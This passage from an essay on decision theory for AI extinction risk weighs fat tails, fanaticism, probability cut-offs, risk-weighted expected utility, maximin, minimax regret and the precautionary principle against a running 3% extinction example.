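Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In the slow version of the table, each step would multiply the utility loss of a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 by only about three while dividing the probability by five, so the total would be finite. He also measured how often output per person collapsed in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. On a middle estimate, a collapse that left people with a tenth as much output as another collapse did was about a thousand times rarer, and the theorem would then apply only to people with a risk aversion of at least 4. But these collapses were national and the rest of the world remained intact, so they are weak evidence about a global disaster.

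Nordhaus's objection to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad is more convincing. Such a function implies that people should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would do this, so he suggests treating zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the worst outcomes have no effect on a decision if no available policy can prevent them. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

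Weitzman himself had limited the loss by giving survival a finite value, the way economists value a life. With a risk aversion of 2 and a value of six years of consumption, his formula makes utility zero when consumption falls to a seventh of today's level. This is the running example's utility function, 7 − 1/*c*, with the utility of death set at zero. If utility can't fall below zero, no disaster in the table lowers it by more than six units, and the whole infinite list lowers expected utility by 1.25% of 6, or 0.075.

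In 2011 Weitzman called the infinity a "side show". He worried about how much the answer depends on the size of the limit, which nobody knows. The table below gives results for a risk aversion of 2. The value of 100 is his rough figure for a human life, and he used 1,000 to illustrate the value of civilisation or of life on Earth.

| Value of what extinction destroys, in years of consumption | Share of one year's consumption worth paying to avoid a 0.5% risk | Break-even extinction risk in the running example |
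|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.04% |

All three losses are finite, yet the planner would accept a 3% risk with the first value and refuse a 1-in-1,000 risk with the last. Nordhaus's reply therefore removes the infinity, but the planner still has to choose the size of the loss, which is almost as hard a problem.

Assuming a fat tail is not always the cautious choice, because a thin tail can look worse once the value of an extra unit of consumption is capped. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two curves that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, and assumes that warming of *T* degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + *T*). With a risk aversion of 2 and no cap, an extra unit of consumption is worth 13 on average under the thin-tailed curve and an infinite amount under the fat-tailed one. If its value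 stops rising once consumption has fallen to a seventh of its level without warming, the averages are 11.2 and 9.0. The thin-tailed average is then higher because that curve gives warming of 3–6°C a probability of 17%, compared with 9% under the fat-tailed one.

### Why extinction from AI is not a fat tail

In the running example, extinction is a single outcome with a 3% probability, rather than a series of ever worse and ever less likely disasters. For the planner with a risk aversion of 2, it lowers expected utility by 3% of 6.77, or 0.20. Uncertainty about the 3% can't make this loss infinite, because even certain extinction would lower expected utility by only 6.77. The dismal theorem is therefore no argument against Proceed. It would become relevant if some outcomes could be worse than extinction without limit, such as suffering on an ever larger scale, or if the planner put unlimited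 value on the future that extinction destroys.

Unlimited gains cause the same problem in the opposite direction. Jones found that a planner with log utility would accept almost any risk in return for infinite consumption, and Growiec and Prettner write that only unbounded utility can overturn their cautious result. Even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite consumption is enough, because a millionth of infinite utility is still infinite.

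However, with log utility this problem arises only with a literal infinity. A one-in-a-million chance of consuming 10⁵⁰ times as much as today would add only about 0.0001 to the expected utility of Proceed. To raise the planner's break-even risk from 18% to 50%, consumption in that one-in-a-million outcome would have to be a number with more than two million digits. Any physical limit on consumption therefore solves most of the problem. Such a limit doesn't help if the value comes from the number of people, because many planners would value a thousand lives a thousand times as much as one.

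### How much future people add

Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. Lowering the chance of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. He estimated 10⁵² lives for a future in space that includes digital minds.

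The philosopher David Thorstad objects that these sums leave out all the dangers that would come later. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world with the same extinction risk *r* in every century, where each century that people survive is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r*, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to five centuries. If *r* is 1%, the value rises from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century. With 10 billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years, one century contains about 12.5 billion lives. On Bostrom's lowest figure, removing a 3% risk would save 300 trillion lives, or 24,000 times as many. People who think extinction risk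 is high and will stay high therefore have less reason to believe that reducing it today has astronomical value.

Defenders of the astronomical figures usually reply that the danger is temporary. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, for example, the hazard rate peaks and then falls. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to become extremely low quite soon and then stay there, and he finds the arguments for this weak.

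But even someone who thinks such a fall in risk is unlikely can get a large expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century from the next century onwards, and a 99% chance that it stays at 3%. Removing this century's 3% risk is then worth about 300 centuries, compared with about one if the risk were certain to stay at 3%. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance.

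In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad makes a similar objection to the population figures. A planet may end up with far fewer people than it could support, and birth rates in much of the world are already too low to keep the population stable. But a few decades of falling birth rates are weak evidence about the next million years, and even a small chance of an enormous population keeps the expected population enormous. In both disputes, the expected value remains astronomical because of futures that the planner thinks are unlikely, so the planner has to decide how much those futures should influence the decision.

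### The case for and against fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any ordinary good outcome for certain. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". In a simple version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in return. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, giving him the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. If you think the chance is lower, he can make up for it by promising to save more lives.

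Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to justify this without accepting something else that looks wrong. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die at once.

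Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they accept every exchange. Someone who stops along the way is timid, because at that point they won't accept a slightly greater risk, however much better the prize would be. The only other possibility is to judge each ticket better than the one before but the last no better than the first, so the tickets can't be ranked consistently.

Bounded utility is a timid view. In the running example, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 gets a utility of 6.92 from rapid growth, and the maximum is 7. That planner would refuse to exchange rapid growth for infinite consumption if this added more than 1.2 percentage points of extinction risk. This seems sensible for consumption, since a person can only use so much. A limit on the value of lives is harder to defend, because a planner close to the limit would refuse to take a tiny extra risk, however many additional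 people it would save.

Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that if value levels off as the number of good lives grows, the importance of saving lives today depends on how many good lives there have already been. Someone who rejects fanaticism might therefore have to find out how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities. They might even prefer a safe option to a gamble while knowing that they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned.

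Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principles behind such arguments also conflict with fanaticism. One principle is that if you would prefer an option whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Consider a gamble that saves two lives with a probability of 1/2, four with a probability of 1/4, eight with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic prefers it to any number of lives it could save. Whatever the gamble's result, the fanatic would therefore exchange it for a second gamble with the same odds but slightly worse outcomes. By the principle, they should prefer the second gamble even before learning the result of the first, which is absurd because the second is worse. Russell finds that weaker versions of the principles still support fanaticism, and that every consistent view is very strange.

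The planner still doesn't have to be a fanatic. Limiting value leads to odd choices in extreme cases, but so do the alternatives, and a decision about a 3% risk is not an extreme case.

### Can the planner ignore tiny probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton defends a more direct remedy, treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. His own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day.

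A cut-off makes the expected loss finite, but Weitzman considered such cut-offs arbitrary. In the slow version of the disaster table, the size of the loss depends heavily on which cut-off the planner chooses. Ignoring every disaster less likely than 1 in 10,000 gives an expected loss of 0.69, while a cut-off of 1 in a million gives 6.3.

The answer also depends on how finely the planner divides events. If a planner with Buffon's cut-off splits the 3% equally between 1,000 ways AI could kill everyone, each has a probability of 0.003%, and the planner ignores them all. Grouping scenarios with the same outcome solves this case, but the planner could also split the outcome, for example by the day the last person dies.

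The philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses a version that avoids this difficulty. The planner ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Splitting extinction into a thousand scenarios then makes no difference, because together they still occupy the worst 3% of the distribution.

Repeated risks are a problem for any cut-off. Someone who ignores a 1-in-10,000 chance of death and takes that risk 1,000 times has a 9.5% chance of dying. They could apply the cut-off to the whole series instead, but then they need to know in advance which choices belong to it.

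### A 3% risk and one person's tiny effect on it

No plausible cut-off would let us ignore a risk of 1–10%. The 3% risk in the running example is 300 times Buffon's cut-off, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38 times that cut-off. The college graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million is below Buffon's cut-off but far above Monton's. We also don't need astronomical numbers to take a 3% risk seriously, since 3% of the 8 billion people alive is 240 million expected deaths.

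One person's effect on that risk can be tiny. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who gives $1,000 pays for a ten-millionth of the programme and so lowers the risk by about 1 in 10 billion. Under Buffon's rule, they would ignore this reduction, although it saves an average of 0.8 lives among people alive today. If every donor followed the rule, nobody would fund the programme. Partly for such reasons, Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023) that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for protecting future generations.

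A planner who decides for everyone doesn't face this problem, because the choice is about the whole 0.1 points.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A planner who takes a 3% risk from AI seriously will probably want to prevent pandemics and nuclear war too. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that preventing every catastrophe can be a mistake even if each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption at that date, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. With a risk aversion of 2, people would give up to 40% of consumption to prevent either one alone, so each project passes the test. But total utility is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they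 prevent both, so they should prevent exactly one. Paying for the first project leaves them poorer, so paying for the second reduces their utility more.

Many small projects can have the same effect. Suppose there are lots of independent catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. People should prevent 17 of them if their risk aversion is 2, but only six if it is 4. Choosing projects in order of value doesn't reliably lead to the best policy. In one example with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest.

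These results concern losses of consumption that people survive. For such losses, a second danger makes preventing the first more valuable, because people who expect to be poorer have more use for whatever they can save. In the two-catastrophe example, people would give up only 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one.

Extinction risks interact in the opposite way. If something else has a 20% chance of killing everyone, removing the 3% risk from AI is worth a fifth less, because the people it saves may die anyway. Reducing the other danger would therefore make work on AI safety more valuable.

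## Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Some decision rules accept every probability and utility in the running example but give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. These rules make a planner more cautious about rare disasters, which is the opposite effect of ignoring small probabilities.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives a reason for wanting a rule that puts extra weight on the worst outcomes. Two people prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but doesn't want to risk getting none. Expected utility theory can represent the second person's preference only by wrongly assigning the second cup a lower value than the first.

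Attributing all caution to diminishing marginal utility also has odd consequences. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, however rich they were. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this person must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $1,000 or win a prize, however large the prize.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative builds up an option's value from its worst outcome. Under Proceed, with a risk aversion of 2, the worst outcome is extinction, with a utility of 0. There is a 97% chance of getting at least ordinary growth, which adds 6.39, and a 70% chance of rapid growth, which adds another 0.52. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by its probability. Buchak first puts the probability through a function *r*. With outcomes ranked from worst (*u*₁) to best (*u*ₙ), risk-weighted expected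 utility is

*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

where *P*ᵢ is the probability of getting *u*ᵢ or better. The function *r* runs from 0 to 1 and never falls. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², improvements that happen only in some cases count for less, so a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth 25 instead of 50. With this function, Proceed scores

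0.97² × 6.39 + 0.70² × 0.52 ≈ 6.27.

Hold back scores 6.39, because its outcome is certain. The planner therefore holds back, although ordinary expected utility favours Proceed by 6.57 to 6.39. The same calculation gives each outcome a new weight:

| Outcome of Proceed | Utility | Probability | Weight when *r*(*x*) = *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 3% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary growth | 6.39 | 27% | 45.1% |
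| Rapid growth | 6.92 | 70% | 49.0% |

The weight on extinction nearly doubles, which accounts for about 60% of the fall in Proceed's score. The rest comes from the lower weight on the boom. The planner's break-even extinction risk falls from 5.6% to 2.1%.

### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, ignores the better outcomes altogether. The planner picks a percentage, such as 5%, and averages utility over the worst 5% of cases. Under Proceed, these are the 3% of cases that end in extinction and another 2% with ordinary growth, so the average is (3 × 0 + 2 × 6.39)/5, or about 2.56. Hold back again scores 6.39. Unlike growth-at-risk, which reports only the boundary of the worst 5%, this measure depends on how bad the cases beyond that boundary are.

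The score depends heavily on the percentage:

| Share of worst cases averaged | Proceed | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 6.39 |
| 5% | 2.56 | 6.39 |
| 10% | 4.48 | 6.39 |
| 50% | 6.22 | 6.39 |
| 100% | 6.57 | 6.39 |

The planner chooses Proceed only when averaging over more than about the worst 67% of cases. If the planner averages over the worst 5%, even a one-in-a-billion extinction risk is enough to rule out Proceed, because those cases include a tiny share of extinction, ordinary growth in the rest, and no rapid growth to offset the loss. If the planner averages over the worst 1%, Proceed scores zero whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 100%. As the percentage shrinks towards zero, the measure becomes maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

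These results make conditional value at risk a poor rule to use alone. A planner could use a weighted average of it and expected utility, but Hold back ranks first once the worst-5% score gets more than about 4.4% of the weight. Buchak's rule with *x*² is less extreme because a large enough gain in utility can outweigh a small risk.

### Is it worse if everyone dies together?

Some people would give extinction extra weight because everyone dies at once. They would consider a 10% chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of 10% of people, whereas Jones treats the two as equally bad.

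*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses two examples that support opposite conclusions about whether people should face a risk together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. If they split up, one of them will certainly die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that they all die, but almost no chance that anyone has to grieve for the others. Schelling thought they should fly together. The US president and vice president, however, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Both considerations apply to human extinction, but having survivors who could rebuild seems much more important than sparing people grief.

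Surveys mostly find no aversion to correlated deaths. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people preferring the gamble with the larger possible death toll, three show the opposite and three are mixed. Answers also depend on the wording. In a question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose a gamble over 400 certain deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 lives. Most of these surveys involve fewer than 1,000 possible deaths, so they are weak evidence of how people see extinction.

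The strongest argument for treating extinction differently is that it also prevents future generations. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, calculates the losses in the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years, extinction would destroy 10¹⁹ years of life. If the survivors of the smaller war restored the population within a thousand years, that war would destroy fewer than 10¹³. On the same assumptions, a 10% chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 10¹⁸ years of life, over a million times the loss from the certain death of 10% of people. This argument supports counting extinction as a larger loss, but a planner who has already counted future people doesn't need to add extra weight for them.

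Evolution may explain why shared risks feel worse than independent ones. Suppose each member of a population has an equal chance of leaving an average of 0.5 or 2 surviving children. If everyone's luck is independent, the population grows by 25% each generation. If one coin flip per generation decides for everyone, the population halves or doubles each time, and its long-run growth rate is zero. If the bad result were no children, the shared risk would eventually wipe out the population. Genes that made people wary of shared risks could therefore spread.

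The difference in this example disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age, as Robson and Robalino (2025) explain in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. It usually returns when they do depend on age, but Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which shared risk to births at young ages speeds up population growth.

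Robson and Robalino also describe experiments in which people stacked boxes for money and lost everything if a laser hit their stack. People took slightly less risk when the same laser shot applied to 30 others, even when their choice affected nobody else. This is decent evidence that many people dislike shared risks, but it doesn't show that a planner should, because a preference that helped genes spread need not be good for people.

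Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on instinct. A purely selfish person has no reason to mind extinction more than their own death. Someone who cares about their descendants does, because those descendants could survive that person's death but not extinction. In this model, a selfish person discounts the future at their own death rate plus the extinction rate, while a family of constant size discounts it only at the extinction rate. A higher extinction risk makes both more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

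Spreading a risk equally can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a planner must choose between giving one person a 20% chance of dying and another no risk, or giving each an independent 10% chance. Both options cause 0.2 deaths on average. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it adds a 1% chance that both die. A planner who always prefers a lower chance of simultaneous deaths would have to put the whole risk on one person.

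### When caution recommends extinction

If some futures are worse than extinction, giving the worst outcomes extra weight can make extinction look attractive. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows this with four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extremely happy life and uses *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which is less cautious than *x*².

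| Future | Value | Probability | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life by expected utility. Under the risk-weighted rule, the same donation does harm, and a donation that peacefully brought about extinction would be better.

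Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse. The leader of a roped group of climbers should arguably give extra weight to the caution of those who would rather turn back. If the same holds for decisions that affect future people, many of whom will be cautious, everyone should act cautiously on their behalf. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction. He doesn't know what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject one of the argument's assumptions.

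The result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction but is sensitive to other inputs. At an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses quickly if the donations improve the odds of a good future as well as changing the chance of extinction.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply with the more practical point that someone worried about a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, replacing a given chance of misery with the same chance of a good future is better than replacing it with the same chance of extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, and a violent attempt could make a miserable future more likely. This is a convincing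 objection to the practical advice, but it doesn't change the risk-weighted ranking of survival and extinction.

They also question the appeal to other people's caution. The lead climber may simply have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Today's choices also affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose parents could have a cautious child with an uncertain future or a bold child with a secure one. Whichever they choose, their child's attitude to risk would favour the other option. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both handles such cases acceptably and respects those attitudes when the same people will exist whatever we choose.

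### Plans that change and choices others can exploit

A planner who gives the worst outcomes extra weight may not carry out their plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a completely safe route to rapid growth, and that the planner faces the running example if they don't. With *x*² and a risk aversion of 2, planning to proceed if the search fails scores 6.58 and planning to hold back scores 6.52, so the planner intends to proceed. But once the search has failed, Proceed scores 6.27 and Hold back scores 6.39, so the planner holds back, even though the plan already allowed for the search failing.

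Someone could exploit this by charging the planner a small fee to commit to proceeding, then another to cancel the commitment when the search fails. The planner would end up holding back, as they would have done anyway, but with less money. A planner who maximises expected utility would proceed in both cases and pay neither fee.

Defenders of such rules can answer that a sensible planner foresees the change of mind, or sticks to the original plan because it was the best overall. That works for a person with enough self-control, but it is less reassuring for a government, whose successors may not feel bound by its plans.

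The rule can also penalise keeping options open. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, civilisation on two planets has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. Both planets would turn out the same way. With *x*², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so the planner would rather end civilisation there, which is worth 0. Waiting before ending it on one planet would give a 50% chance of being able to end it on the other too. This extra option lowers the score from −2 to −15.5, even though it ought to help, because the added middle outcome takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia. For similar reasons, the rule can lead people to refuse free information. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information may mislead, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this defence doesn't apply to refusing a useful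 new option.

A simpler rule would give special treatment to any outcome below a fixed level of utility. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* reports a proof by Martin Peterson that this kind of aversion to catastrophe violates principles even weaker than those behind expected utility.

The function *r* is also a free parameter. In the running example, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 switches from Proceed to Hold back when the exponent passes about 1.57. The break-even risk falls from 3.2% at an exponent of 1.5 to 1.0% at an exponent of 3. This isn't a decisive objection, because expected utility also has a free parameter, risk aversion. But a planner who picks the exponent after seeing the result can justify either choice.

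### How to avoid counting caution twice

The utility function already contains a lot of caution. The table compares break-even risks in the running example with and without Buchak's extra weights.

| Utility of consumption | Expected utility | With *r*(*x*) = *x*² |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 53% | 26% |
| Risk aversion of 1 | 18% | 7.2% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 2.0% | 0.7% |

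Combining the two kinds of caution is legitimate if they measure different things. Utility should describe how much better one outcome is than another, and *r* should describe how much the planner dislikes taking chances. But economists often estimate utility from the chances people take, so combining it with *r* can count the dislike of risk twice.

Suppose someone has log utility and also uses *x*². To them, a coin flip between today's consumption and twice as much would be worth 1.19 times today's consumption. An economist who assumed that this person maximised expected utility would infer a risk aversion of about 4.5 instead of 1. The person's true break-even risk in the running example is 7.2%. Using the economist's estimate would give 0.6%, and applying *x*² as well would give 0.2%. A planner who wants to use extra weights should therefore estimate risk aversion from something other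 than gambles, such as how people judge transfers between rich and poor, or estimate utility and *r* together.

The value of a year of life has the same problem, because it comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who uses *x*² gives a 1-in-10,000 risk of death a weight of about 2 in 10,000, so they pay twice as much to avoid it as their utility alone would justify. If most people behave this way, a year of life that appears to be worth six years of consumption is really worth three. With that correction and a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk rises from 2.1% to 3.8%, so the planner who uses *x*² now goes ahead at a 3% risk.

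## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Most of the calculations so far start from a single probability of extinction, usually the running example's 3%. Forecasters' estimates run from well under 1% to more than 50%, and a planner may doubt that a decision should rest on any one of them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates the difference with an example from Jon Elster. If pressed, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

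Some decision rules need no probabilities, and others need only a range. The table gives the running example's utilities for the planner with a risk aversion of 2, whose utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Each column is something that might be true about AI.

| | AI would bring rapid growth | AI would bring ordinary growth | AI would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 6.92 | 6.39 | 0 |
| Hold back | 6.39 | 6.39 | 6.39 |

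Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that is worse than another in some cases and better in none, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. This rule doesn't settle the choice here, because Proceed is better in the first column and Hold back is better in the third.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the planner picks the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is 0 under Proceed and 6.39 under Hold back, so the planner holds back. They would do the same if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

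Maximin stops working once holding back can also end in extinction. The Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier implies about a 2% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from causes other than AI. If the table includes any such risk, the worst outcome is 0 for both options, and maximin gives the planner no reason to prefer either. This is true even if Proceed has a 90% chance of killing everyone and Hold back has a one-in-a-billion chance. The planner could leave out the baseline risk as too unlikely to matter, but that requires a judgement about probability, which maximin was meant to avoid.

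Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best the planner could have achieved in the same circumstances. If AI would kill everyone, proceeding gives 0 and holding back gives 6.39, so proceeding has a regret of 6.39. If AI would bring rapid growth, proceeding gives 6.92 and holding back gives 6.39, so holding back has a regret of 0.52 (calculated before rounding). The planner therefore also chooses Hold back under this rule.

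Minimax regret and maximin often disagree, although people sometimes confuse them. A planner who values every unit of consumption equally, and a year of life at six years of today's consumption, would have a regret of 10.53 from missing the boom and 6.65 from extinction. That planner proceeds under minimax regret but holds back under maximin. With log utility, the planner switches to Proceed if rapid growth exceeds 28% a year, which is within the range that Growiec and Prettner expect after an AI takeover that goes well.

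*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as the most an option can fall short of the best choice across the cases a planner lists. The result therefore depends on which cases are included. Suppose the planner adds a case where a pandemic will kill everyone unless AI stops it, and where AI would also bring rapid growth. With a risk aversion of 2, holding back now has a maximum regret of 6.92, compared with 6.39 for proceeding, so a planner minimizing maximum regret proceeds, however unlikely the pandemic is.

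The distance also depends on which options the planner lists. Under minimax regret, the planner who values every unit of consumption equally proceeds with the first AI design. Now engineers offer a second design, which would kill everyone if the first is safe and bring rapid growth if the first would kill everyone. Each design then has a maximum regret of 17.18, because choosing the wrong one means extinction when the other would have brought rapid growth. Holding back still has a maximum regret of 10.53, so adding the second design makes the planner switch from the first design to holding back, even though the planner doesn't choose the second.

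The rule can still be useful when the planner has a well-defined list of possibilities, because readers can see exactly which ones the answer depends on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to choose how much computing power AI companies should devote to safety, considering 13 versions of how safety research might work. It measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk, relative to the best allocation on a fixed grid. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that minimising regret across models justifies faster emission cuts than averaging the models does.

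### Can precaution forbid every option?

Governments have written similar ideas into law as the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) compares two versions. Almost anyone could accept the version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

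Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because nobody can prove that either Proceed or Hold back is safe. If we hold back, people may die of diseases that an AI boom would have cured, or in a pandemic that better technology would have stopped. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value gains of the same size, fear new technologies more than familiar hazards, and tend to think of nature as benign. A planner who counts deaths from AI but treats deaths from ageing as normal makes the same mistake of overlooking some dangers.

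The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, which Sunstein discusses in his later essay. Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and one that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would take the second. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

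- The planner has no reliable probabilities.
- The planner cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The risky option could lead to an outcome that the planner can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that everyone who works on the subject seems to agree on this.

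In the running example, the condition about gains is the difficult one. With a risk aversion of 2, the boom adds 0.52 units of utility, about a twelfth of what extinction would take away, so a planner might claim to care little about it. With log utility, the boom adds nearly a third as much as extinction would take away. If AI also gave people centuries of extra life, hardly anyone could call the gain unimportant. The planner therefore still has to value the outcomes before applying Gardiner's principle.

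Sunstein worries that the principle is trivial when all its conditions hold, because people don't need philosophy to know they should avoid a possible catastrophe when doing so means giving up almost nothing. When they would have to give up a lot, the condition about gains fails. A society that paid heavily to prevent every uncertain catastrophe could have nothing left for other disasters that are 90% likely.

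He does reject one popular objection, that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Refusing a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of success would be absurd, but someone who has no probabilities doesn't know that the odds are that good. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. He later advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks strong protection against an AI catastrophe can be reasonable on those grounds when waiting for more information would be imprudent.

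This is good advice, but it leaves a lot to judgement. *There is no core to precaution* argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single rule or formula can capture precaution, and points to the varied practices that navigators use to stay safe. A planner could accept that and still need a rule for this decision, preferably one that uses what people do know about the probabilities.

### Using the worst probability in a range

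Planners are rarely completely ignorant of the risk. A planner who can't defend 3% may still believe that the extinction risk is between 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for 2100, and 10%, the AI researchers' highest median. These figures cover different events and periods, so the range is only illustrative. If it lay entirely above or below the planner's break-even risk of 5.6%, the planner could decide without narrowing it, but it includes 5.6%, so the planner needs another rule.

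In maxmin expected utility, the planner calculates expected utility under every probability distribution they consider possible and judges each option by its lowest result. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), write the score of an option *f* as

*J*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the expected utility of *f* under *P*,

where *C* is the set of possible distributions. If *C* contains only one, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

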